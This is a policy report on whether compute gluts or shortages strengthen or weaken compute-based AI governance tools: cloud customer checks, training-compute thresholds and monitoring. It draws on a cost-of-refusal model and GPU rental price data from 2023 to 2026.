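# How a Compute Glut or a Compute Shortage Changes the Effectiveness of Compute-Based AI Governance

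## Compute as a point of control, and how to tell a glut from a shortage

Compute-based AI governance regulates artificial intelligence through the chips and computing power ("compute") that AI systems need. Its main tools are customer checks by cloud companies, legal duties that begin above a set amount of training computation, and monitoring of who runs what and where. All of them act on a commodity with a market price. In a shortage, buyers queue for chips and sellers pick their customers, while in a glut, chips sit unrented and sellers compete for anyone who will pay. Nobody has directly tested whether the tools work equally well in both conditions, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence.

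### Chips, clusters and rented computing

Modern AI runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A FLOP, the unit of computation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip now some generations old, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. A thousand A100s would need about a year at that speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties. Real training would take longer because it never keeps chips at full speed.

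Large models need thousands of chips working on one problem and constantly exchanging results. A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough to act as a single machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s (the A100's successor) draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The fast links are a large part of what a buyer pays for, because without them the chips can't act as a single machine.

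Developers use this hardware for training and inference. Training builds a model by feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its predictions improve. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers. A training run ties up a big cluster for weeks or months, whereas one copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, but popular services run a great many copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and development.

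OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Computing power is sold by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The largest sellers are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are smaller, younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 of them worldwide, of which 10 to 15 operate at meaningful scale in the United States. Some AI developers also rent out spare chips, and some tenants sublet, so the owner of a chip may not know who is using it.

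### Why compute

Sastry and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI and several universities and policy institutes, compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of an AI system. They rated compute the easiest to govern, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable because a large AI data centre covers the area of several football fields and needs building permits, cooling and a heavy power supply. An operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, but hiding a large site is expensive. Satellite images can show the building, but not what the machines inside are computing. Compute is also quantifiable: inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas no one has a good measure of talent. It is excludable, meaning that the holder of a chip can refuse or disconnect users. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost,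 but a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's.

Finally, few companies can make the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that AI chips required in 2025.

The market cycle affects some of these properties much more than others. Rental prices don't change how large a data centre is or how easily chips can be counted. They do affect exclusion, because a holder of compute must be willing to turn a customer away and lose the revenue. Concentration varies along the supply chain. Manufacturing stays in a few hands throughout the cycle, and ownership has recently become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute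 at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a customer refused by one of those five can try a hundred smaller firms. For customer checks, the number of sellers with spare chips probably matters more than the number of factories.

Compute gives regulators much less control over models that already exist. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's parameters can run a copy on modest hardware, and Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators will not find every such copy. Compute-based tools therefore target the training of large models and very large deployments.

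### The three tools, and what "effective" means for each

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a provider, meaning any company that rents out compute, to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and, in some versions, what the customer is doing. The idea comes from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed it for the United States partly to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips but not from renting them. They saw an advantage in rental, because a government cannot recall an exported chip, while a provider can cut off a customer at any time and already meters the customer's use for billing. Their scheme would cover only customers above a set amount of compute, and would have providers keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers.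 The natural measure of success is the share of prohibited customers whom providers refuse or cut off, including those who come through a shell company or a sublet. Providers can't calculate that share because they don't know how many prohibited customers they missed.

A training threshold is an amount of training computation, in FLOP, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, but they think a threshold should not by itself settle which safeguards a model needs. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, and would find it hard to evade the threshold by using less, since less compute generally makes for a less capable model. A threshold can be judged by the share of risky models that lie above it and the share of models above it that deserve the attention.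 A very low threshold would catch every risky model, but it would also catch many that don't deserve the attention and create too much paperwork for the regulator.

Monitoring means finding out where chips are, who uses them and for what kind of work. Sastry and colleagues list options ranging from public information about data centres to compulsory reports by providers, an international chip registry, and systems that report the type of a job without exposing the customer's data. Much of the necessary data may already exist. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to calculate how much compute the training used. More detailed information, such as what data went into a model, would require access to the customer's code. The paper also lists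 evasion as an unsolved problem. Effectiveness again has two measures, the share of chips whose location and holder the regulator knows and the share of large jobs whose user and type it knows. A government could know where most chips are and who holds them, yet know very little about the jobs they run.

Lennart Heim is an author of all four works that supply these definitions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent teams would be.

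### Signs of glut and shortage

In a compute glut, capacity sits idle at current prices and sellers compete for customers. In a shortage, buyers cannot get capacity at current prices and sellers choose whom to serve. The terms do not simply mean that compute is cheap or expensive, as the following breakdown of the cost of a GPU-hour shows.

McKinsey modelled a single Nvidia B200 chip over five years. It estimated that about 38 cents of each dollar of rent goes to running the chip and the business around it, 54 cents to depreciation (the purchase price spread over the chip's life), and 8 cents to profit before interest and tax. If rents fell by a tenth, the owner would no longer recover the full cost. But the chip is already paid for, so the owner would still do better to rent it out than to switch it off unless rents fell by more than roughly 60%. Rents between running cost and full cost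 are the clearest price sign of a glut. The true floor may be lower, since an owner who has leased a building must pay for it even if the chip is off. Electricity alone costs about 11 cents per GPU-hour for an H100, according to Lenovo figures cited by the cloud vendor Lyceum.

| Sign | In a glut | In a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | Below full cost, at worst close to running cost | Above full cost; rents rise even on old chips |
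| Idle capacity | Sellers hold unrented chips | Sellers have none, though tenants may sit on chips they are not using |
| Waiting time | Capacity available at once | Months, or no date at all |
| Contracts | Short terms, little or no prepayment | Long terms, heavy prepayment |
| Small buyers | Pay close to what large buyers pay | Pay a premium, or find no seller |

No single row is enough to tell a glut from a shortage. The rent on any given chip falls as newer chips arrive. According to McKinsey, the list price of an A100 hour fell by 52% between 2021 and 2025, a period that included a well-known GPU shortage. A falling rent on an old chip is therefore weak evidence of a glut, while a rising rent is strong evidence of a shortage. Idle capacity also needs a benchmark. McKinsey estimates that a neocloud's returns disappear once utilisation drops below 80%. Sellers start to come under pressure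 at that point, but utilisation below 80% does not necessarily mean there is a glut.

Nearly every sign appeared in 2026. One-year rents for the H100 had risen by almost 40% by the time SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* was published. It described on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of GPU, with tenants keeping theirs despite the higher prices. Later in the year SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find clusters, knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted the whole contract paid in advance. Then, in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply".

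The overhang did not extend to every type of capacity. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that rents were rising for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller clusters without them. Musk's own company rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in the claim, but the split is plausible. It is important for governance because training a frontier model requires the scarce large clusters, while the plentiful smaller ones are enough to run a stolen model or adapt an existing one. "Glut" and "shortage" therefore describe a type of capacity at a given time, and a statement about the compute market as a whole can be wrong about both types.

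### The cycle and the long-run trend

Despite these swings, the price of computation keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, the chip cost of a fixed amount of training drops by about a third each year and by about 70% in three years. This estimate uses purchase prices rather than rents, as does the longer series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026), which also excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

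Swings in rents are easy to confuse with the trend because the two are of similar size over a year or so. A 40% rise in rents, like that of early 2026, cancels roughly ten months of the trend for a renter. The trend is also uneven. Epoch AI finds growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then nearly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But the trend accumulates, while swings in rents reverse. Swings happen because supply responds slowly. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so capacity that a company orders during a shortage may come online during a glut.

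The trend weakens compute governance in any market. Better algorithms also weaken it, because they reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance, and quotes Sastry and colleagues' judgement that AI becomes "somewhat less governable" each year. If a threshold becomes less effective during a glut, the glut may have had little to do with it, and the same would have happened during a shortage, perhaps some months later.

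### Two expectations

Many people expect a glut to weaken all three tools. Providers with idle capacity would ask paying customers fewer questions, cheap compute would let developers unknown to regulators do large training runs, and surplus chips would end up with many owners who are hard to trace. Many also expect a shortage to strengthen the tools, because a handful of suppliers with long waiting lists can turn customers away without losing sales and are easy to monitor.

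Both guesses are reasonable, but both have weaknesses. A FLOP threshold catches more models when FLOP are cheap, so a glut could raise the share of risky models above the threshold while also greatly increasing the regulator's work. Sellers do choose among customers in a shortage, but evidence from 2026 suggests they favor those who can pay in advance, and a prohibited customer may easily be able to do that.

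## What theory predicts: prices, spare capacity and the incentive to screen customers

The company that runs a rented cluster can see who is using it and switch it off, while officials can do neither. Most proposals for compute governance therefore make providers gatekeepers, private firms that check customers on the government's behalf. But a provider that turns away a customer loses a sale, and how much it loses depends on whether another customer is waiting for the chips. Economic reasoning gives fairly clear predictions about customer checks and less precise ones about thresholds and monitoring.

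### Compute providers as gatekeepers

In the checks Egan and Heim describe, a customer whose project would cross the compute threshold gives the provider proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it). The provider compares the answers with government registers, asks in general terms what the compute is for, and looks into any subletting. It then watches for changes, such as a customer who planned to run a finished model but whose usage looks like training. Warning signs that could lead to a report to the government include money of unclear origin, heavy data traffic to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider also keeps a running total of chip-hours, with alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches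 the threshold without passing the checks loses access.

Heim and colleagues generalise this into four roles for the provider. A securer protects models and data from theft. A record keeper stores who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. A verifier checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their jobs match their descriptions. An enforcer slows, limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and closing accounts highly feasible with existing tools, and identity checks likely feasible if the process is rigorous. They think current security would stop opportunistic attackers but not persistent experts.

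Some of these roles cost a provider much more than others. Good security attracts customers, and providers already keep most of the records for billing. Verification takes staff time and may put off customers who value privacy, and enforcement means losing the sale. Market conditions should therefore matter most for enforcement. They should also matter for verification, because a provider that badly wants to keep a customer has a reason not to check them closely.

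Both proposals were written when chips were scarce, and their assumptions reflect that. Egan and Heim argued that a provider could know in advance which customers would cross the threshold, even though compute use only adds up as the work proceeds, because scarcity forces customers to request large clusters ahead of time and negotiate with a sales team. Heim and Egan (2023) wrote in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate, "given their current scarcity". In a glut, a customer may be able to get several times as many without talking to anyone. The running total of chip-hours would still work, but the provider would learn about the project later, perhaps when much of the training was complete.

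Egan and Heim also expected the rules to affect only a few providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, which can easily afford a compliance department. Heim and colleagues thought that having few providers would also make it harder for a developer to evade a threshold by splitting a training run among several companies, each of which would see only a part. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were slightly above current models, the developer would need more than ten providers. Heim and colleagues thought it would be hard to find that many with enough capacity.

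That argument is weaker now that more than 100 neoclouds exist, and weaker still if many of them have spare capacity, but it still has some force. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, each part of a split run could still be close to 10²⁶ FLOP, which Heim and Egan calculate would take 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% of full speed. No provider would overlook a customer of that size. Using smaller parts would require many more providers, and coordinating them would slow the training. Splitting is a more realistic danger for runs only slightly above the threshold.

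### What it costs to refuse a customer

A small model shows how the market affects a provider's choice. It is an illustration with invented round numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that a suspicious customer wants to rent a block of chips. If the provider accepts, it earns the customer's rent minus the cost of running the chips. If it refuses, it may find a replacement who pays the market rent, or the chips may stand idle. The expected cost of refusal is

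[(Ps − C) − r(Pm − C)] × H

where Ps is the hourly rent that the suspicious customer offers, Pm is the market rent, C is the running cost per hour, r is the chance of finding a replacement, and H is the number of GPU-hours. The purchase price of the chips does not appear because the provider has already paid it. A provider that cares only about money refuses when the penalty it expects for accepting is larger than this cost.

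Take 1,000 GPUs for a year, or 8.76 million GPU-hours, with a running cost of $0.50 an hour.

| Market | Market rent | Suspicious customer's offer | Chance of a replacement | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glut, rents still well above running cost | $2.00 | $2.00 | 20% | $10.5 million |
| Deep glut, rents near running cost | $0.70 | $0.70 | 20% | $1.4 million |
| Shortage, no premium | $4.00 | $4.00 | 100% | $0 |
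| Shortage, premium of $1 an hour | $4.00 | $5.00 | 100% | $8.8 million |
| Shortage, premium of $3 an hour | $4.00 | $7.00 | 100% | $26.3 million |

Deals on this scale are realistic. In Haranas and Martin (2026), *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*, a manager at the reseller World Wide Technology gives the example of a customer renting 1,000 Nvidia B300s for a year at $5 an hour each, or about $45 million. A reseller who takes 5% of that would lose only about $2 million by refusing the deal. Middlemen therefore have less to lose from a refusal than owners do, and they have no chips of their own that could sit idle.

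The first and third rows illustrate the usual argument for expecting checks to work better in a shortage. When a provider is certain to find a replacement customer at the same rent, turning a customer away costs it nothing, so even a slight risk of a penalty is enough to make it refuse. In the glut, refusing costs the provider $10.5 million.

The result changes if a barred customer, meaning one whom the rules forbid a provider to serve, offers a premium over the market rent. When a replacement is certain, the running cost and the market rent are the same whichever customer the provider serves, so refusal costs it only the gap between the two customers' offers. A premium of $1.20 an hour is enough to make refusal in the shortage as expensive as in the first glut. A shortage therefore helps only while barred customers cannot outbid the others.

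There is reason to think that some of them can. In a shortage, rents have not risen enough to match demand, which leaves room for a higher offer, and a customer whom most sellers refuse has more reason to make one. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s at a time when Chinese companies were running short of both rented chips and legal alternatives. This hardware price does not show what such buyers would pay in rent, but it suggests that some have a lot of money to spend.

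The second row holds because an occupied chip earns hardly more than an idle one as rents approach running cost, so the provider loses little by refusing a customer. The temptation to accept a suspicious customer is greatest when many chips are idle but rents have not yet fallen far, which is likely to be early in a glut. In a very deep glut, a provider could again lose little money by refusing, at least if it has no large debts.

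In the model, the chance of finding a replacement customer is fixed, but in practice it depends on what other providers do. If a new rule makes many of them drop the same kind of customer, they all look for replacements at the same time. Something like this happened after the US remote-access rule of November 2026, under which foreign data centres need an American licence to rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes Asian data centres courting American customers and a fall of about 7% in B300 rental prices within a month. The rule may not have caused the whole fall, but a strict rule can create some of the spare capacity that makes compliance expensive, especially in regions where barred customers made up much of the demand.

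### What providers stand to lose by accepting

The fine needed to deter a provider also varies with the market. If a provider in the first glut thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $105 million to make refusal more profitable.

Banking shows that smaller fines can sometimes work. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators hardly enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties until 1985, and that few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. Even adjusted for inflation, that fine is much smaller than $10.5 million. The episode is encouraging for record keeping and reporting by compute providers. But a bank that files a report usually keeps the customer, so the episode is weak evidence that modest fines would make providers give up large contracts.

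Fines are also a weaker deterrent for a company close to bankruptcy, because it cannot pay more than it has. A glut pushes companies into this position. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* lists heavy borrowing among the risks neoclouds are taking. If a firm will miss its next loan payment without a new tenant, the prospect of a fine two years later is unlikely to make it turn that tenant away. Criminal liability for managers would be harder to ignore, since they could still be prosecuted after the company failed.

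Chip suppliers, as well as regulators, can pressure providers to screen their customers. Stan relays a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they will get none if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia now wants a list of a neocloud's customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates chips. The threat of losing an allocation works because chips are scarce. If a new chip earns $1 an hour more than its full cost, a neocloud that loses an allocation of 1,000 chips gives up $8.8 million a year. In a glut, when rents are below full cost, new chips would lose money, so a neocloud would have no reason to fear losing its allocation.

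This is a stronger argument for the shortage than the one about replacements, because a premium from one barred customer may not make up for the loss of all future supply. But it depends on the supplier continuing to threaten to cut off supply, and Nvidia may have much less reason to do so when it has unsold chips.

Heim and Egan would not rely on commercial motives for screening in any market. Some cloud companies already investigate large customers, at least to make sure they will be paid. But companies often do only what the letter of the law requires, and their directors' duty to maximise profits encourages this. Studies of other gatekeepers who compete for customers, such as vehicle inspectors, can show how much these incentives change behaviour in practice.

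### Thresholds: the same line, more people able to cross it

When GPU rents fall, more developers can afford to cross a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The run that Heim and Egan described takes about 69 million GPU-hours, so every dollar off the hourly rent saves the developer $69 million. Each fall in rents adds developers to the regulator's list if their budgets lie between the old cost of the run and the new one. A modest fall could add many developers if many have budgets in that range, but it would add almost none if only a few giant companies are near the limit. Estimating how many there are requires cost calculations and forecasts.

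A glut confined to small clusters may leave the number of runs that cross the threshold almost unchanged. Egan and Heim expected a wide gap in compute use between ordinary users and frontier developers, with few customers near the threshold. If large clusters became cheap, more customers could fall within that gap.

Raising the threshold to keep a regulator's workload manageable would be a mistake unless the models had also become less risky, because the price of a training run has no bearing on what the finished model can do. A regulator with a longer list of less familiar developers might still be tempted to raise it.

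In a shortage, the list of customers above the threshold stays short, and most of the names on it will be familiar. But a shortage also gives developers more reason to find ways to train good models with less compute, and some of those models will fall below the threshold. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) makes the related point that export controls can push foreign competitors into innovative research of their own. Egan and Heim anticipated the problem and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly and lower it if training became more efficient. In a shortage, officials may see few large runs and conclude that a review can wait.

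### Monitoring: fewer companies to watch, but closer to their customers

Monitoring depends less on rents than on how many companies have chips to offer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies incompleteness as the main weakness of providers' records. Each provider's records cover only that provider, and they leave out the chips that companies run on their own premises. Somebody has to combine the records to notice that one customer is using several providers.

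If providers compare customers directly with one another, the work grows much faster than the number of providers. Five providers form 10 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. A central office would need only one connection to each provider, so it would cope much better with a market of many providers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. They warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Heim and Egan also propose a simpler measure, in which providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region, including contracts below the threshold. A sudden rise in small contracts from one country could mean that developers there were splitting up their work.

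A glut makes it harder to screen customers. More providers have compute to sell, contracts are shorter, and customers who dislike scrutiny can go elsewhere. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring cloud users on the required scale is legally and commercially viable, and it is surely less viable commercially when providers badly need customers. Cheap small clusters also make it easier to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that governance through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient, and that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave such models ungoverned.

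In a shortage, fewer companies sell compute, and they have closer ties to their customers. Heim and Egan observe that developers often get access to scarce chips through strategic partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. Developers who can't rent enough compute may also build their own data centres. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer who are partners, or parts of one company, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from fast progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. A regulator may therefore receive only a few reports during a shortage, but have less reason to believe them. Data on who holds the chips can show how much ownership shifts between shortage and glut, but not whether the reports are accurate.

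### Could a glut help?

One argument for the opposite conclusion is that plentiful chips make smuggling less profitable. A smuggler's profit is the difference between the black-market and legal prices, minus the costs and risks of the trade. Scarcity raises what desperate buyers will pay, as the $2.8 million rack suggests.

The opposite view lay behind the AI Diffusion Rule, a since-dropped American export rule that strictly capped chip imports by a middle tier of countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule was meant to reduce the surplus compute that could eventually reach China. Both views can be correct. Smuggling can become less profitable because it has become easy, with more sellers who ask no questions and more smugglers competing. A low black-market price would then indicate that controls were failing. The number of chips that reach barred users is a better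 measure of how well controls work than the profit on each chip. The closest precedents are past chip gluts and the export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s.

A glut may also end with fewer providers. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, expects that some neoclouds would go out of business if the AI bubble burst, and notes that about 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies launched around the turn of the century no longer existed by mid-2003. The survivors would be fewer and richer, which is closer to the market that Egan and Heim had in mind. But before the weak companies fail, they spend months or years with idle capacity and little fear of fines. When they do fail, their creditors will want to sell the chips to the highest bidder, so hardware could scatter among many buyers while providers consolidate. Earlier busts that left surplus machines to dispose of are the best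 guide to which effect is larger.

Governments could buy capacity cheaply. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and to separate AI developers from data centres, as American law once separated commercial from investment banking. The separation would remove much of the incentive to collude that worries Heim and colleagues. A public cloud would help less with customer checks, because a customer it barred could rent from another provider.

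A government could use public money more directly by promising to rent, at the market rate, any block of chips that a provider had denied to a barred customer. Under the refusal model, refusing would then cost the provider nothing, because a replacement customer would be certain even in a glut. For the 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, the government would pay $17.5 million a year and get the computing power in return. But providers would have a motive to call ordinary customers suspicious so they could rent spare chips to the government, so somebody would have to check the refusals. No one appears to have tried such a scheme.

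Politics makes these benefits uncertain. War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025) predicts that powerful interests would respond to a crash by pushing harder for looser export controls. Chatham House says the United States might impose new controls to protect its lead, and that black markets could limit their effect. Companies with unsold chips would have a motive to lobby for permission to sell to more customers, and the legal record can partly show whether such lobbying succeeds.

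### Private power in a shortage

In a shortage, a provider that mistakenly refuses a lawful customer loses nothing if another customer is waiting to pay the same rent. It can therefore turn away everyone who looks slightly risky. In a glut, a refusal can leave capacity unrented, so the provider has a reason to find out whether its suspicion is correct. A shortage looks excellent when measured by how many barred customers are refused, but that measure excludes the lawful customers refused with them.

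Chip sellers' conduct in November 2026 fits this prediction. The American rule requires a licence above a certain amount of computing power. Nvidia's own earlier limit applied to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. The sellers in the CNBC report went further than either and ruled out any rental to a Chinese company. They may have had good reasons, such as uncertainty about the new rule, but these private companies restricted access in a way the government had not. They could do so at little cost because other buyers wanted the chips.

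Such decisions matter more in a concentrated market. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two thirds of the global cloud market. A developer whom all three refuse in a shortage may have nowhere else to go, and some of these providers compete with it in AI. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when developers may have compute at a given scale, and an appeals process. Such rules would be most useful in a shortage, when a customer who loses access by mistake cannot replace it. Cloud enforcement records and data on who gets capacity in a shortage can show whether providers refuse customers because the law requires it or mainly because it is convenient.

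## Cloud market data from 2023 to 2026

A provider loses less by turning a customer away when it can easily find another, and rental prices are the most detailed public evidence of how easily it can. These prices are easy to misread because most compute is sold under private contracts and the firms that publish price indices collect different kinds of prices. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one measure of H100 rental prices rose by almost 40% while another from the same research firm fell slightly.

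### How the indices are built

List prices are the easiest to collect because providers post them for on-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment. But SemiAnalysis points out that providers usually fix their on-demand prices and let occupancy vary. They raise prices only when their chips stay fully rented and cut them only when too many are unrented. Posted prices therefore stay flat for months and then change suddenly, often after contract rents have moved.

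Ornn, a price-data company, uses completed rentals instead. Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn describe Ornn's index as the first to rely only on completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Silicon Data, a competitor, measures hourly on-demand rents. The two Silicon Data indices behind CME Group's planned futures cover neoclouds but not hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

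SemiAnalysis surveys the contract market, which accounts for most rental volume. Every month it asks more than 100 buyers and sellers what they pay or charge for a one-year H100 contract, and it publishes the 25th-to-75th percentile range. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few it arranges itself. SemiAnalysis also produces a composite index. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as an hourly weighted average of prices from many venues. The index gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds or marketplaces, and for the H100 it also includes the survey results.

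These methods can produce quite different prices for the same chip in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, 29% higher. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers usually negotiate discounts. The advertised median counts every listing equally, whether or not anyone rents at that price.

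Nobody can say which figure is more accurate, because there is no complete record of rentals to compare them with. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) examined how missing quotes affect price benchmarks, using data from Vast.ai, an online marketplace for GPU rentals. It notes that none of its sources provides the true prices of unobserved offers. CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced its own H100 index in July, citing the lack of a widely established reference price.

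The American futures regulator, the CFTC, has the same difficulty. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) lists obstacles to a mature market in compute futures, including opaque private deals and a few large providers that may be able to influence prices. Willkie's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) calls the opacity of the rental market a central concern of the CFTC's request for comment. An AI regulator that wanted to tighten customer checks whenever chips became plentiful would need price information that the CFTC doesn't yet have.

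The safest way to compare rental prices is to track one chip in one index over time. Even then, a price change may reflect the chip's age, the contract length or the customer's size as well as scarcity.

### The H100, from one shortage to the next

SemiAnalysis' H100 figures go back to 2023 and are the longest consistent record for a single chip. All prices are in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | One-year contract (25th–75th percentile) | On-demand | Composite index |
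|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |

In late 2023 the composite price was more than twice the one-year contract price. Part of that difference comes from the composite's heavy weighting of hyperscalers, which tend to charge more, but it also suggests that customers without a contract paid high prices for the few chips left over.

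Contract rents then fell for two years. The midpoint of the one-year range dropped 44%, from about $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Some of this decline was due to the H100's ordinary ageing, since Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips were arriving and most of the industry expected them to push H100 rents down much further. SemiAnalysis also describes a buyers' market before late 2025, with neoclouds holding large inventories and undercutting one another to keep chips occupied. This was the closest the market had come to a glut since 2023, but it was mild, because even the lowest contract rents stayed far above the cost of electricity. If gluts weaken customer checks, as is usually expected, checks should have been laxer in 2025 than in 2023 or 2026, but price data cannot confirm this.

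Contract rents started rising over the winter, passing $2 by late January 2026 and reaching $2.35 in March. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and use far more computation than chatbots. Anthropic's annualised revenue almost tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. Supply tightened at the same time. Memory prices had risen several-fold in a year, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had increased, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters.

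The H100 rented for $2.35, about the same as in the spring of 2024, two years earlier. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years before. A chip normally loses much of its rental value in that time, so the renewals are better evidence of a shortage than the 40% price rise, which started from an unusually low point.

The composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 while on-demand H100s went from available to sold out. An official who followed only that index would have thought the market was calm during its tightest months since 2023. This is most likely because hyperscalers' posted prices, which hardly moved, had a large weight in the index. A price index can also continue to include prices at which nobody can buy.

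### The Blackwell surge

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. According to Ornn data cited by the venture investor Tunguz (2026), the hourly rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. The March price followed a weak winter in which new supply had almost erased the B200's premium over the older H200. Prices tended to jump when major AI models were released, which suggests that developers and their customers were competing for chips to run them.

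Providers also charged increasingly different prices for the same chip. Tunguz found that the gap between the lowest and highest B200 prices had more than doubled since September 2025. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, where prices move with demand, when Ornn's average was below $5. A particular customer could therefore pay much more or less than the average, and one whom most sellers reject may have to buy from an expensive provider.

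Rents went on rising until the autumn. Ornn's B200 price was around $6 in late August and close to $10 in early November.

### Rationing by contract

Sellers used more than price to ration scarce chips. A separate post by Tunguz (2026) reports that CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting single servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

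Renting chips on a long contract is usually cheaper than renting them on demand. Silicon Data found that by April 2026 some long contracts cost more, because companies paid extra to be sure of having chips later (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

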